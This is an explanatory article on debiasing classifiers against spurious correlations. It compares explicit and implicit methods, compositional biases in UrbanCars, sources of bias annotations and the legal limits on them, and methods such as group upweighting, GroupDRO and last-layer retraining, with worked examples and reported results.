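# Explicit and implicit debiasing: methods with and without bias annotations, and how they handle several biases at once

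## What are explicit and implicit debiasing, and what is a compositional bias?

Debiasing means training a classifier not to rely on features that merely happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. Explicit methods use labels for the misleading feature, such as the background of each training image. Implicit methods have no such labels, so they must infer from the data or from a model's mistakes which examples don't fit the misleading pattern. Researchers developed and tested most methods of both kinds on data with a single misleading feature. Real data often contain several at once, and a method that handles one may fail on such data.

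### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the running example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do very well on the training photographs by recognising the background and ignoring the bird. It will then fail on a landbird standing by a lake. The correlation between background and label is spurious because the task is to identify the bird. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. Calling a classifier biased therefore requires first deciding what its predictions should depend on.

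A bias variable is a feature, such as background or gender, that correlates with the label in training but should not decide the prediction. A shortcut is a bias variable that a trained model relies on, so the data can contain the correlation without the model having the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect some well-known shortcuts: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. Some of these correlations exist in the world, like the one between wolves and snow, and some come only from the way people gathered the data, like the copyright tag. Both kinds are fragile, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious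 Correlations in Machine Learning*, explain that such correlations are called "spurious" because they tend to change when the data shift.

Standard training does nothing to prevent shortcuts. Its formal name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it minimises the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the model, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. If 95 photographs in 100 show the bird against its usual background, those 95 dominate the average. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, describe the result as a local minimum: the loss on the few exceptions stays high, but the overall loss is low enough that training has little reason to move on. A large network can also memorise the exceptions one by one, which brings the training loss down further without teaching it anything about birds.

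### Groups, and two ways to average over them

A bias annotation records the value of an example's bias variable. Annotations show which examples are bias-aligned, with the value that is usual for their class, and which are bias-conflicting, with a different value. For instance, a waterbird on water is bias-aligned, and a waterbird in a forest is bias-conflicting. Examples that share a class and a value for each annotated bias variable form a group. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and each additional two-valued bias variable doubles the number.

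Average accuracy counts every example equally, so on biased data it mostly reflects how the model does on the aligned examples. Unbiased accuracy corrects for this by averaging the group accuracies with equal weight, regardless of group size. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies. Suppose conflicting examples make up 5% of each class, and a model has 99% accuracy on both aligned groups and 50% on both conflicting groups. Its average accuracy is about 96.6%, but its unbiased accuracy is 74.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 50%.

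### The explicit/implicit division

The distinction between explicit and implicit debiasing comes from Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, first posted in April 2021. They drew it while criticizing how the field compared its methods, arguing that protocols differed from paper to paper, data sets left many forms of bias untested, and some systems had access to hidden knowledge or had settings tuned to the test set. Later authors adopted the terms, including Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), who write in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* that explicit approaches require knowing the bias variables and which training samples are bias-aligned, while implicit ones assume no prior knowledge of the bias variables.

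An explicit method uses bias annotations in training. GroupDRO, for instance, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. An implicit method trains without bias annotations, in one of two broad ways. Some implicit methods guess which examples conflict with the bias, usually from the errors of a reference model, a second model that is deliberately biased or under-trained. Learning from Failure works this way. Others regularise the network, adding a penalty that discourages it from relying on only a few dominant features, without guessing about individual examples.

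(The same two words mean something else in work on word embeddings, where *DebIE* (2021) calls a bias specification explicit if it lists attribute words as well as the target words, and implicit if it lists the target words alone.)

### Supervision comes in degrees

The line between explicit and implicit debiasing is less clear in practice than the names suggest. In some cases every training example is annotated. In others only the validation set is, the data that developers hold back from training to choose settings and decide when to stop. A method can therefore train without any annotations and still depend on them for those choices. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes methods designed to run without group annotations in its comparison, but selects the best checkpoint of each by worst-group accuracy, which can't be computed without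 knowing the groups. Such methods are implicit by the definition above, but they still use supervision, because trying many settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy feeds a fair amount of information about the bias into the final model.

Developers sometimes know the kind of bias but have no record of where it occurs. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) calls this knowing the "bias context". For example, someone who knows that backgrounds can mislead a model can swap the backgrounds in the training images without labelling any of them. Such targeted augmentation doesn't fit very well into either the explicit or the implicit category. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) gives it its own category, separate from methods that use shortcut labels, methods that infer pseudo-labels, and general-purpose augmentation or regularisation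 that needs no information about the shortcut.

In the most extreme setting, developers have no bias annotations for training or validation and don't know what kind of bias to expect. *SAGE* (2026) addresses this setting by clustering the data to derive stand-in labels and generating a synthetic, balanced validation set. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training distribution but imply that different features will stay reliable, so no procedure can tell a shortcut from a real cue using the training data alone. Implicit methods therefore rely on an assumption, most often that the misleading feature is the one a network learns most easily.

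Papers divide this scale differently. *NeuronTune* (2025) uses three categories, supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised, and counts methods that infer groups from a model's errors as semi-supervised. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses three different categories, which are mitigating a known bias, training for robustness without bias supervision, and discovering the bias after training. A method's label is therefore less informative than a description of which annotations its developers used and at what stage.

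### Two biases at once: UrbanCars

A compositional bias is present when the same data contain two or more bias variables, so that an example can agree with some and conflict with others. Han and colleagues, who use the term "compositional biases", give the example of visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. The misleading cues can include an unbalanced distribution of answers, the wording of the question and the objects in the scene. In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) found that gender, attractiveness and lipstick could all act as biases for the labels "young" and "old" in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity portraits, and that most images carried more than one of these biases.

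Natural data make it hard to say how strong each bias is, which is why much of the evidence comes from constructed data sets. The one to keep in mind is UrbanCars, built by Li and colleagues. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background behind it and a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars (sedans, hatchbacks) from country cars (trucks, vans). Backgrounds are also urban or country, an alley or a forest road, and so are the objects, a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set the background matches the car's class 95% of the time and so does the object, and the two are independent of each other once the class is fixed. That makes eight groups, four for each class:

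| Background | Object | Share of the class | Images out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual | usual | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 3,610 |
| unusual | usual | 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% | 190 |
| usual | unusual | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | 190 |
| unusual | unusual | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 10 |

Each class has 4,000 training images, so about ten of them conflict with both biases, few enough for a network to memorise. The validation and test sets are balanced across the eight groups. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports 1,000 images in each set, so each group has 125.

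Li and colleagues compare a model's accuracy on unusual images with its in-distribution accuracy, which is the average of the group accuracies weighted by the training shares in the table. They report three gaps, each measuring the drop from in-distribution accuracy on one kind of image. The background gap covers images where only the background is unusual, the object gap covers those where only the object is unusual, and the joint gap covers those where both are. They write the gaps as negative numbers, so closer to zero is better.

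Worst-group accuracy cannot replace these. With two biases, the worst group is nearly always the one that conflicts with both, so you can't tell from a low score which bias caused it. For example, a classifier might get 98% right when background and object are both usual, 60% when only the background is unusual, 96% when only the object is unusual, and 40% when both are. A second classifier with the 60 and the 96 swapped would have the same worst-group accuracy (40%), unbiased accuracy (73.5%) and in-distribution accuracy (about 96%). But the first has a background gap of 36 points and no object gap, while the second has the reverse, so they would need quite different repairs. Worst-group accuracy can even improve while one of the single-bias gaps widens, as Alavi proves in a simplified model.

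With standard training, a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, reached 97.6% in-distribution accuracy on UrbanCars, with a background gap of 15.3 points, an object gap of 11.2 and a joint gap of 69.2. The joint gap is far larger than the sum of the other two. When both the background and the object were misleading, the network was right only about 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

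Alavi's model gives a plausible reason. It is a linear classifier in which each cue casts a vote, weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. For a bias that agrees with the class 95% of the time the odds are 19 to 1, and the weight is ln 19, or about 2.94. Write s for the weight of the real cue, the car itself. If a set F of the biases conflicts with the class and the rest agree, the classifier is right exactly when

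s + (weights of the biases that agree) − (weights of the biases in F) > 0.

When only the background conflicts, its contribution and the object's cancel, so the prediction depends on the car. When both conflict, their contributions add, and s has to exceed 2 × 2.94 = 5.89. This corresponds to odds of 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, so the car's shape would have to identify the class more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them. A deep network does not simply add contributions like this, but the arithmetic would lead us to expect the pattern of two modest gaps and one very large one.

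Coverage is the share of the bias variables that a method is given information about or can alter. Annotating only the backgrounds in UrbanCars covers one of the two bias variables, so coverage is one half. More data of the same sort does not raise coverage. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) train with pairs of images that differ only in something irrelevant, and they point out that many pairs may all repeat one variation and omit the others.

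### Several biases, or missing combinations?

Compositional bias involves two difficulties. First, each bias has its own effect, and a model may rely on any of them. The background gap and the object gap measure this, and each is based on a group with a fair number of training images, 190 per class. Second, some combinations hardly occur. A model could in principle learn to discount an odd background from one group and an odd object from the other, and still do badly when both are odd.

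Images that conflict with every bias quickly become rarer as the number of biases grows. In one of Alavi's test beds, a network must tell cats from dogs while a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating each agree with the label 95% of the time, again with 4,000 training images per class. If the four biases are independent, about two images per class conflict with exactly three of them, and only one image in 160,000 conflicts with all four. The expected number of such images in the whole training set is 0.05, so the group that was only small in UrbanCars is very likely empty here. A method that works by giving more weight to the worst group would then have no images in that group to weight.

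Combinations can also be missing from the training data when there is only one bias. *SpurBreast* (2025), a collection of breast MRI scans, includes a training split in which every image with a tumour came from a Caucasian patient and every image without one came from an Asian patient. Annotating ethnicity in that split adds no information, because it coincides with the label in every image. *Change is Hard* (2023) distinguishes spurious correlation from a more extreme case it calls attribute generalisation, in which a value of the attribute appears only in the test data.

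It also matters whether the biases are independent. Background and object are independent by design in UrbanCars, but biases in natural data often are not. In portraits, for example, lipstick and gender clearly go together. If background and object in UrbanCars always changed together, the two groups of 190 images would be empty, and we could not tell whether a model relied on the alley or on the fire hydrant, however much training data we had.

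## When are bias annotations available?

Bias annotations exist mostly where someone recorded the misleading feature for another purpose or deliberately put it into the data. For some tasks, nobody could list all the features to record, and the law restricts recording certain facts about people. Annotations can also be incomplete or wrong, or describe an attribute that the model doesn't use.

### Where annotations come from

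CelebA is the most familiar annotated dataset. Each of its 202,599 portraits has 40 yes-or-no labels for facial attributes, so it is easy to use one attribute as the class and another as the bias variable. Researchers usually use hair colour as the class and gender as the bias. Non-blond men outnumber blond men about fifty to one, and blond men make up only 0.86% of the training images, as Shrestha and colleagues report. Few other datasets have close to 40 labels per image.

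Metadata is a second source of bias annotations, and it takes almost no extra effort to obtain. Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue, records which hospital supplied each image. Delzer and Bender use images from two of the hospitals, one producing pinkish images and the other more purple ones. If one hospital mainly does preventive examinations and the other treats cancer patients, colour will predict cancer, and the hospital record can serve as the bias annotation, as could a record of the scanner. However, the shortcut is the colour rather than the image's origin, so the metadata can stand in for it only as long as each hospital's images keep their own tint.

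In synthetic data, the program that creates the images also sets the value of every bias variable and can record it. Biased MNIST, which Shrestha and colleagues built, places a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other features correlate with the digit, including its colour, its position, the background colour and the shapes in the other cells. The experimenter chooses the probability that each feature takes its usual value for the digit, normally 70% in training. Every image therefore has seven correct annotations, which is rare for photographs.

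Data gathered from the web generally have none of this. The roughly 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, the standard collection for object recognition, come with a class label but no systematic record of background, texture, lighting or watermarks. Someone could in principle go back and annotate one of these. For visual question answering it isn't even clear what the annotators should write down. Shrestha and colleagues tried four ways of defining the bias variable in GQA-OOD, a data set for this task:

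| Definition of the bias variable | Groups |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer is common or rare for its kind of question | 2 |
| The type of answer, such as a colour or an object | 115 |
| The answer itself | 1,833 |
| The type of answer together with the main concept in the question, such as the colours of bags | 133,328 |

All four are reasonable, but none covers every misleading cue in the picture and the question. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that annotating every such source of bias is unrealistic.

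### What the law allows

European data protection law prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are personal data but are not in these categories. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems who need special-category data to detect and correct bias.

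*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and inserted a new Article 4a, which keeps the old conditions. Providers may process special-category data only where this is strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, control access, and not pass the data to other parties. They must also document why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

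Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, where the possible bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. It does not require these additional users to look for bias. The Omnibus also postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but according to its recitals, the exception should apply earlier so that providers can prepare lawfully. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, is consistent with the postponement and puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

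Under these conditions, a developer who wants to annotate ethnicity may have to explain why an implicit method, which works from the inputs and class labels, would not have been enough. Because the annotations must be deleted, someone who retrains the model a few years later may need to collect them again. The ban on passing the data on also makes it hard to turn an annotated collection into a public benchmark.

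American credit law is stricter for most loans. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids a lender to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the bank regulator's examination manual, lists the exceptions as of December 2024, including legally required monitoring and self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) introduced the self-test exception but otherwise kept the ban for credit other than mortgages. For certain home loans, by contrast, the *ECOA Regulation B Final Rule* (2017) from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, describes a requirement to collect information about applicants. A mortgage lender may therefore have the annotations an explicit method needs when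 a credit card issuer with the same bias in its data does not.

A lender that has the annotations may still be limited in how it can use them. Regulation B also bars lenders from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. It seems debatable whether giving more weight to some training examples because of the applicant's race would count as considering race in a credit transaction.

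### Annotating only some of the examples

Where annotation is possible but expensive, developers can annotate a sample and estimate the rest. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains one model to predict the bias variable, using both the annotated and the unannotated examples, then uses its predictions as annotations to train a second model to do well on the worst group. With annotations for between 0.6% and 1.5% of the examples, depending on the data set, this method performed almost as well as methods that had all of them.

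Estimated labels are not always safe to use directly. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2022) found that existing fairness methods could do worse than standard training when only part of the data had group labels. Its proposed method also trains a classifier to predict the group, but uses the prediction only when the classifier is confident and otherwise assigns a random group label. Random errors are less likely to skew training in one direction than a classifier's systematic mistakes.

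The predictor has to cope with the original problem in reverse. In UrbanCars, urban cars nearly always appear against urban backgrounds, so a model trained to recognise the background could learn to recognise the car. Only the conflicting images discourage this, and a small sample contains few of them. One per cent of an UrbanCars class is 40 images. On average two of these have an unusual background and two have an unusual object, but the expected number with both is 0.1. A sample that is just about adequate for one bias will therefore usually contain no example at all of the rarest combination. (Annotating every image for only one of the two biases is a different kind of incompleteness, with its own effects.)

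### How much do wrong labels matter?

In a reproducibility study from April 2026, Delzer and Bender ran the same corrections twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels they derived using Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

SpRAy starts from a model that has already learned the shortcut. For each image, it computes a heatmap of how much each part of the image, or each internal feature of the network, contributed to the prediction. It then places similar heatmaps close together. If the model classifies some images by their colour and others by their shape, the two kinds should form separate clusters. A person inspects the clusters, decides which reflect a shortcut, and labels all the images in a cluster at once.

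The study used five image datasets, each with one designated bias. In Squares, a synthetic dataset, the task is to tell dark red squares from bright ones, and the bias is the brightness of the background. Two datasets come from CelebA. In one, the class is smiling and the bias is the opacity of a watermark that Delzer and Bender added. In the other, the class is blond hair and the bias is gender. In Camelyon17, the bias is the hospital. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles, whose maturity correlates with their size.

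All datasets except Follicles came in two versions, each with 1,000 images (800 for training and 200 for validation). In the symmetric version, the bias took its usual value in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this skew, and the other was split evenly. A bias-conflicting group had eight training images and two validation images. Delzer and Bender chose such small numbers to resemble medical settings where data are scarce.

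They first trained a ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, on each version with standard training, and then applied five corrections to the same biased network. Four of these need group labels:

- DFR (Deep Feature Reweighting) retrains the last layer on a subset in which all groups have equal size.
- GroupDRO reweights the groups by their loss, here starting from the biased network instead of from scratch.
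- P-ClArC looks for a direction inside the network that corresponds to the bias, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC looks for the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.

The fifth, CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation), needs no group labels. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

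SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent, first with true labels and then with SpRAy labels:

| Data set | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
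| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Averaged over these five rows, replacing true labels with derived ones reduced the gain over the uncorrected network from 5.9 to 2.0 points for DFR, from 7.3 to 6.5 for GroupDRO, from 13.9 to 10.7 for P-ClArC and from 15.4 to 12.1 for RR-ClArC. Three of the four methods therefore kept a good part of their benefit. But this average leaves out the four versions where SpRAy failed, including both with gender as the bias. A developer without true labels could not have used these methods on those versions.

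The individual entries are also noisy. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about three images in 1,000, yet RR-ClArC scored seven points higher with SpRAy labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender think this is probably because the validation set has only two images per conflicting group, too few to choose settings reliably. A difference of two or three points in the table therefore means little.

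CFKD did best in most rows, but it still requires annotation. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so a data set of 1,000 images requires about 4,000 judgements. In the experiment, a second network trained on a balanced version of the data made these judgements, so CFKD had information the other methods lacked. In practice, a human expert would make them, and would need to recognise the class but not know the bias in advance.

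### Why label accuracy can mislead

About 96% of the SpRAy labels for the smiling data are correct, but labelling every image as bias-aligned would have been 98% correct, because only 2% of the images conflict with the bias. A method that gives the rare groups extra weight depends on those groups containing the right images. SpRAy assigned 30 non-smiling portraits to the conflicting group, and only six of them belonged there.

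Annotation errors do more harm when a dataset has several biases. If annotators label the backgrounds in UrbanCars and get 5% of them wrong, an error rate most people would accept for a single label, they will correctly flag 190 of the 200 unusual backgrounds in each class. They will also wrongly flag 190 of the 3,800 usual ones, so half of the flagged images are mistakes. If they label the objects equally well, with independent errors, about 36 images per class will appear to conflict with both biases, but only nine of them really do, so three-quarters of the images labeled as the rarest group don't belong there.

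Human labels have errors of this kind too. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's attribute labels are known to be inconsistent and partly inaccurate. Splitting a continuous feature into two values adds ambiguity. In the smiling data, a watermark with 49% opacity and one with 51% get different labels, and many follicles are close to the cutoff between small and large.

### Correct labels for the wrong attribute

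An annotation can also be accurate and still miss what the model relies on. When Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to the blond-hair data, the images often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Background colour apparently correlated with hair colour in their subsample, and it isn't among CelebA's 40 attributes. In symmetric Camelyon17, the most conspicuous cluster consisted of images partly covered by a black bar. These all came from one hospital and, in that sample, all showed healthy tissue. The hospital labels were correct, but they did not distinguish images with the bar from images without it.

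Gender may be too broad a label. A network can pick up on beards, hairstyles, make-up or the shape of the chin, and a single yes-or-no annotation records none of these separately. This might help to explain why true gender labels helped so little. On the symmetric blond-hair data, the uncorrected network had an unbiased accuracy of 72.7%, and the four methods with true labels reached between 73.0% and 74.5%. CFKD, which does not depend on naming the attribute, reached 79.1%, and on the asymmetric version it gained 11 points while the others gained at most 2.4. The evidence is only suggestive, because the smallest group has eight images, which are very few for learning anything as varied as faces. Delzer and Bender blame DFR's failure mainly on this scarcity.

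### The cost of another bias

Annotating a new bias variable requires another pass over the data. At an assumed five seconds per image, labeling one more attribute would take about 280 hours for all of CelebA and nearly 1,800 hours for ImageNet's training set. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, may reduce this work considerably, but someone still has to specify the attribute.

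The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of biases. Alavi's test bed of cats and dogs, with 8,000 training images and four biases, would need 32,000 annotations if nobody had recorded the biases during construction. The rarest groups would most likely still be empty, and although annotation can show which ones are, filling them requires new data.

Annotating only a sample also takes a lot of work. If 5% of a class conflicts with a bias, an annotator has to look at about 200 images to find ten that conflict with it. With two independent biases of this strength, the annotator has to look at about 4,000 images to find ten that conflict with both, which is as many as each class in UrbanCars contains.

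All these figures are for biases that someone has already thought of. Shrestha and colleagues point out that people may discover a bias only years after the data came into use. ImageNet appeared in 2009, but Li and colleagues did not report until 2022 that networks trained on it were using a watermark in Chinese characters as a cue for cardboard boxes.

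## How do explicit methods use annotations, and how well do they handle one bias?

Some explicit methods use bias annotations to change how much each group counts in training, so that the few bias-conflicting examples have more influence. Others use them to change what the network learns, for instance by making the bias variable hard to recover from its internal features. With a single annotated bias, rebalancing the groups has worked well. On CelebA, it typically raises accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, from below 60% to 80–90%.

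### Upweighting and subsampling

Group upweighting divides each example's loss by N_g, the number of training examples in its group g:

minimise Σᵢ (1/N_g(i)) · loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Every group then has the same total weight, because N_g examples with weight 1/N_g add up to 1.

CelebA, with hair colour as the class and gender as the bias, shows how much this changes. The group sizes below roughly follow the proportions that Shrestha and colleagues report, scaled down to 10,000 training images. The losses are invented, and the weights are rescaled so that the average weight per image is 1.

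| Group | Images | Average loss | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 4,250 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Non-blond men | 4,250 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Blond women | 1,414 | 0.40 | 1.77 |
| Blond men | 86 | 1.20 | 29.07 |

In standard training the average loss is 0.131, and blond men contribute only 8% of it despite having by far the highest loss per image. With upweighting the average is 0.4375, and blond men contribute 69%. If a change to the network halved the loss on blond men, to 0.60, but doubled the loss on non-blond men, to 0.10, the ordinary average would rise by 0.016 while the upweighted average would fall by 0.14. Standard training would therefore discourage the change, and upweighting would encourage it.

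Subsampling balances the groups by discarding images until every group is the same size as the smallest. In the example this leaves 4 × 86 = 344 of the 10,000 images. The full CelebA training set has 162,770 images, including 1,387 of blond men, so subsampling would keep 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images, or 3.4%. Even so, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, credit Idrissi and colleagues with showing in 2021 that carefully tuned subsampling and reweighting can compete with more elaborate methods.

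### GroupDRO

Upweighting sets the weights by group size, but the smallest group isn't always the hardest. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, sets them by loss instead. The standard version comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its objective is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss on group g. An equivalent form gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1:

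min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

The two are equivalent because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. In training, however, jumping to whichever group is currently worst can be unstable, so the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
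2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network using the gradient of the example's loss, multiplied by the group's new weight.

Suppose the four groups above each start with a weight of 0.25, and the step size is 0.01, the value in Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. To keep the arithmetic short, this example updates all four groups at once, using their average losses. The weight of blond men becomes 0.25 × exp(0.01 × 1.20) = 0.2530. The four new weights add up to 1.0044, so rescaling them to sum to 1 brings the weight of blond men to 0.2519.

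| Group | Average loss | Weight after 1 update | Weight after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 0.10 | 24.92% | 15.9% |
| Non-blond men | 0.05 | 24.90% | 15.1% |
| Blond women | 0.40 | 24.99% | 21.4% |
| Blond men | 1.20 | 25.19% | 47.6% |

A single update barely changes the weights, but the changes compound. The last column assumes the losses stay the same for 100 updates. In real training, the loss on blond men would fall as their weight grew, and if blond women became the worst group, the weight would start moving to them.

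Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training, upweighting and GroupDRO on three data sets. One was CelebA. For the second, Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of them onto the usual background for their class. It has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. In the third, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

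| Data set | Standard training | Upweighting | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image data sets, upweighting achieved most of the gain. The 5.6-point difference between upweighting and GroupDRO on CelebA could be due to chance, as the two figures have standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.3 points. But on MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than standard training. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others, which GroupDRO avoids by reducing a group's weight once its loss is low.

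They also asked whether a better choice of fixed weights could always match GroupDRO. If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, some set of weights gives the same solution. Neural network losses aren't convex, and for the non-convex case they give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. One value of the parameter keeps the worse of the two losses at 0.6, but for any fixed weights, the weighted average loss is lowest at one of two other values, where one point has a loss of 1.0.

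### Why strong regularisation is needed

Once a large network has memorised the rare images, the losses for all groups are close to zero, so giving the rare groups more weight has little effect. Balanced sampling makes memorisation easier because it repeats the rare images. If each group supplies a quarter of the images in one pass through CelebA's training set, the network sees each of the 1,387 blond men about 29 times.

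Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 on CelebA in three ways. The table gives its accuracy on the worst group, first on training images and then on test images:

| Regularisation | Standard training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, trained to convergence | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |

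With the usual settings GroupDRO made no difference at all. The second row uses an ℓ2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, with λ raised from 0.0001 to 0.1. The network could no longer fit every image, so the objective determined which errors it made. Standard training sacrificed the rarest group, while GroupDRO kept all four groups accurate at a cost of about two points in average accuracy. Stopping early had a similar effect. (The penalty did not help the language model BERT on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.)

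Regularisation does not close the gap between training and test accuracy equally for all groups. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√N_g to each group's loss, where C is a tuned constant and N_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, which did best on the Waterbirds validation set, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. GroupDRO then gives more weight to the small group, whose training loss understates its test loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, although average accuracy fell by about three points. On CelebA, where the smallest group is much larger, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

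### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) splits a network into an encoder and a last layer. In the notation of *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), the encoder f_enc turns an image x into a list of d numbers, z = f_enc(x), and the last layer f_cls turns z into a score for each class. Developers first train both parts in the standard way, then freeze the encoder and fit a new last layer by logistic regression on z, using a second set in which all groups have equal size. DFR therefore needs bias annotations only for this second set, which is much smaller than the original training set.

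DFR can only work if the encoder has learned the real feature as well as the misleading one. Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced the method, checked this by testing Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on the grey ones. When the background matched the bird in every training image, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight on ordinary images.

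Kirichenko and colleagues also used Dominoes, a data set in which each image has a simple digit on top and a second picture below, and only the lower picture determines the class. When the digit agreed with the class in every training image, the networks misclassified every mismatched image in the worst group. A new last layer could still recover the class if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but this worked much less well for cars and trucks, which are harder to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that fitting the new layer to held-out images worked clearly better than reusing the training images, probably because the encoder had already memorised the exceptions in the training set.

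One of the d numbers can also mix the two features. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured how much a network relies on each feature in Dominoes. They swapped the digit or the lower picture for one from another image and compared how much each swap changed the network's output. After standard training, the lower picture accounted for 69.9% of the total effect. DFR raised this to 81.6%, but a network trained without the correlation reached 95.6%. Chew and Wang attribute most of the problem to the pooling step just before the last layer, which averages each feature over the whole image and so blends digit and picture. When they replaced the average with a trainable weighting of image locations, the lower picture's share rose to 95.2%. DFR may therefore correct many wrong predictions while the network still relies considerably on the bias.

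### Adversarial removal, bias-only branches and IRM

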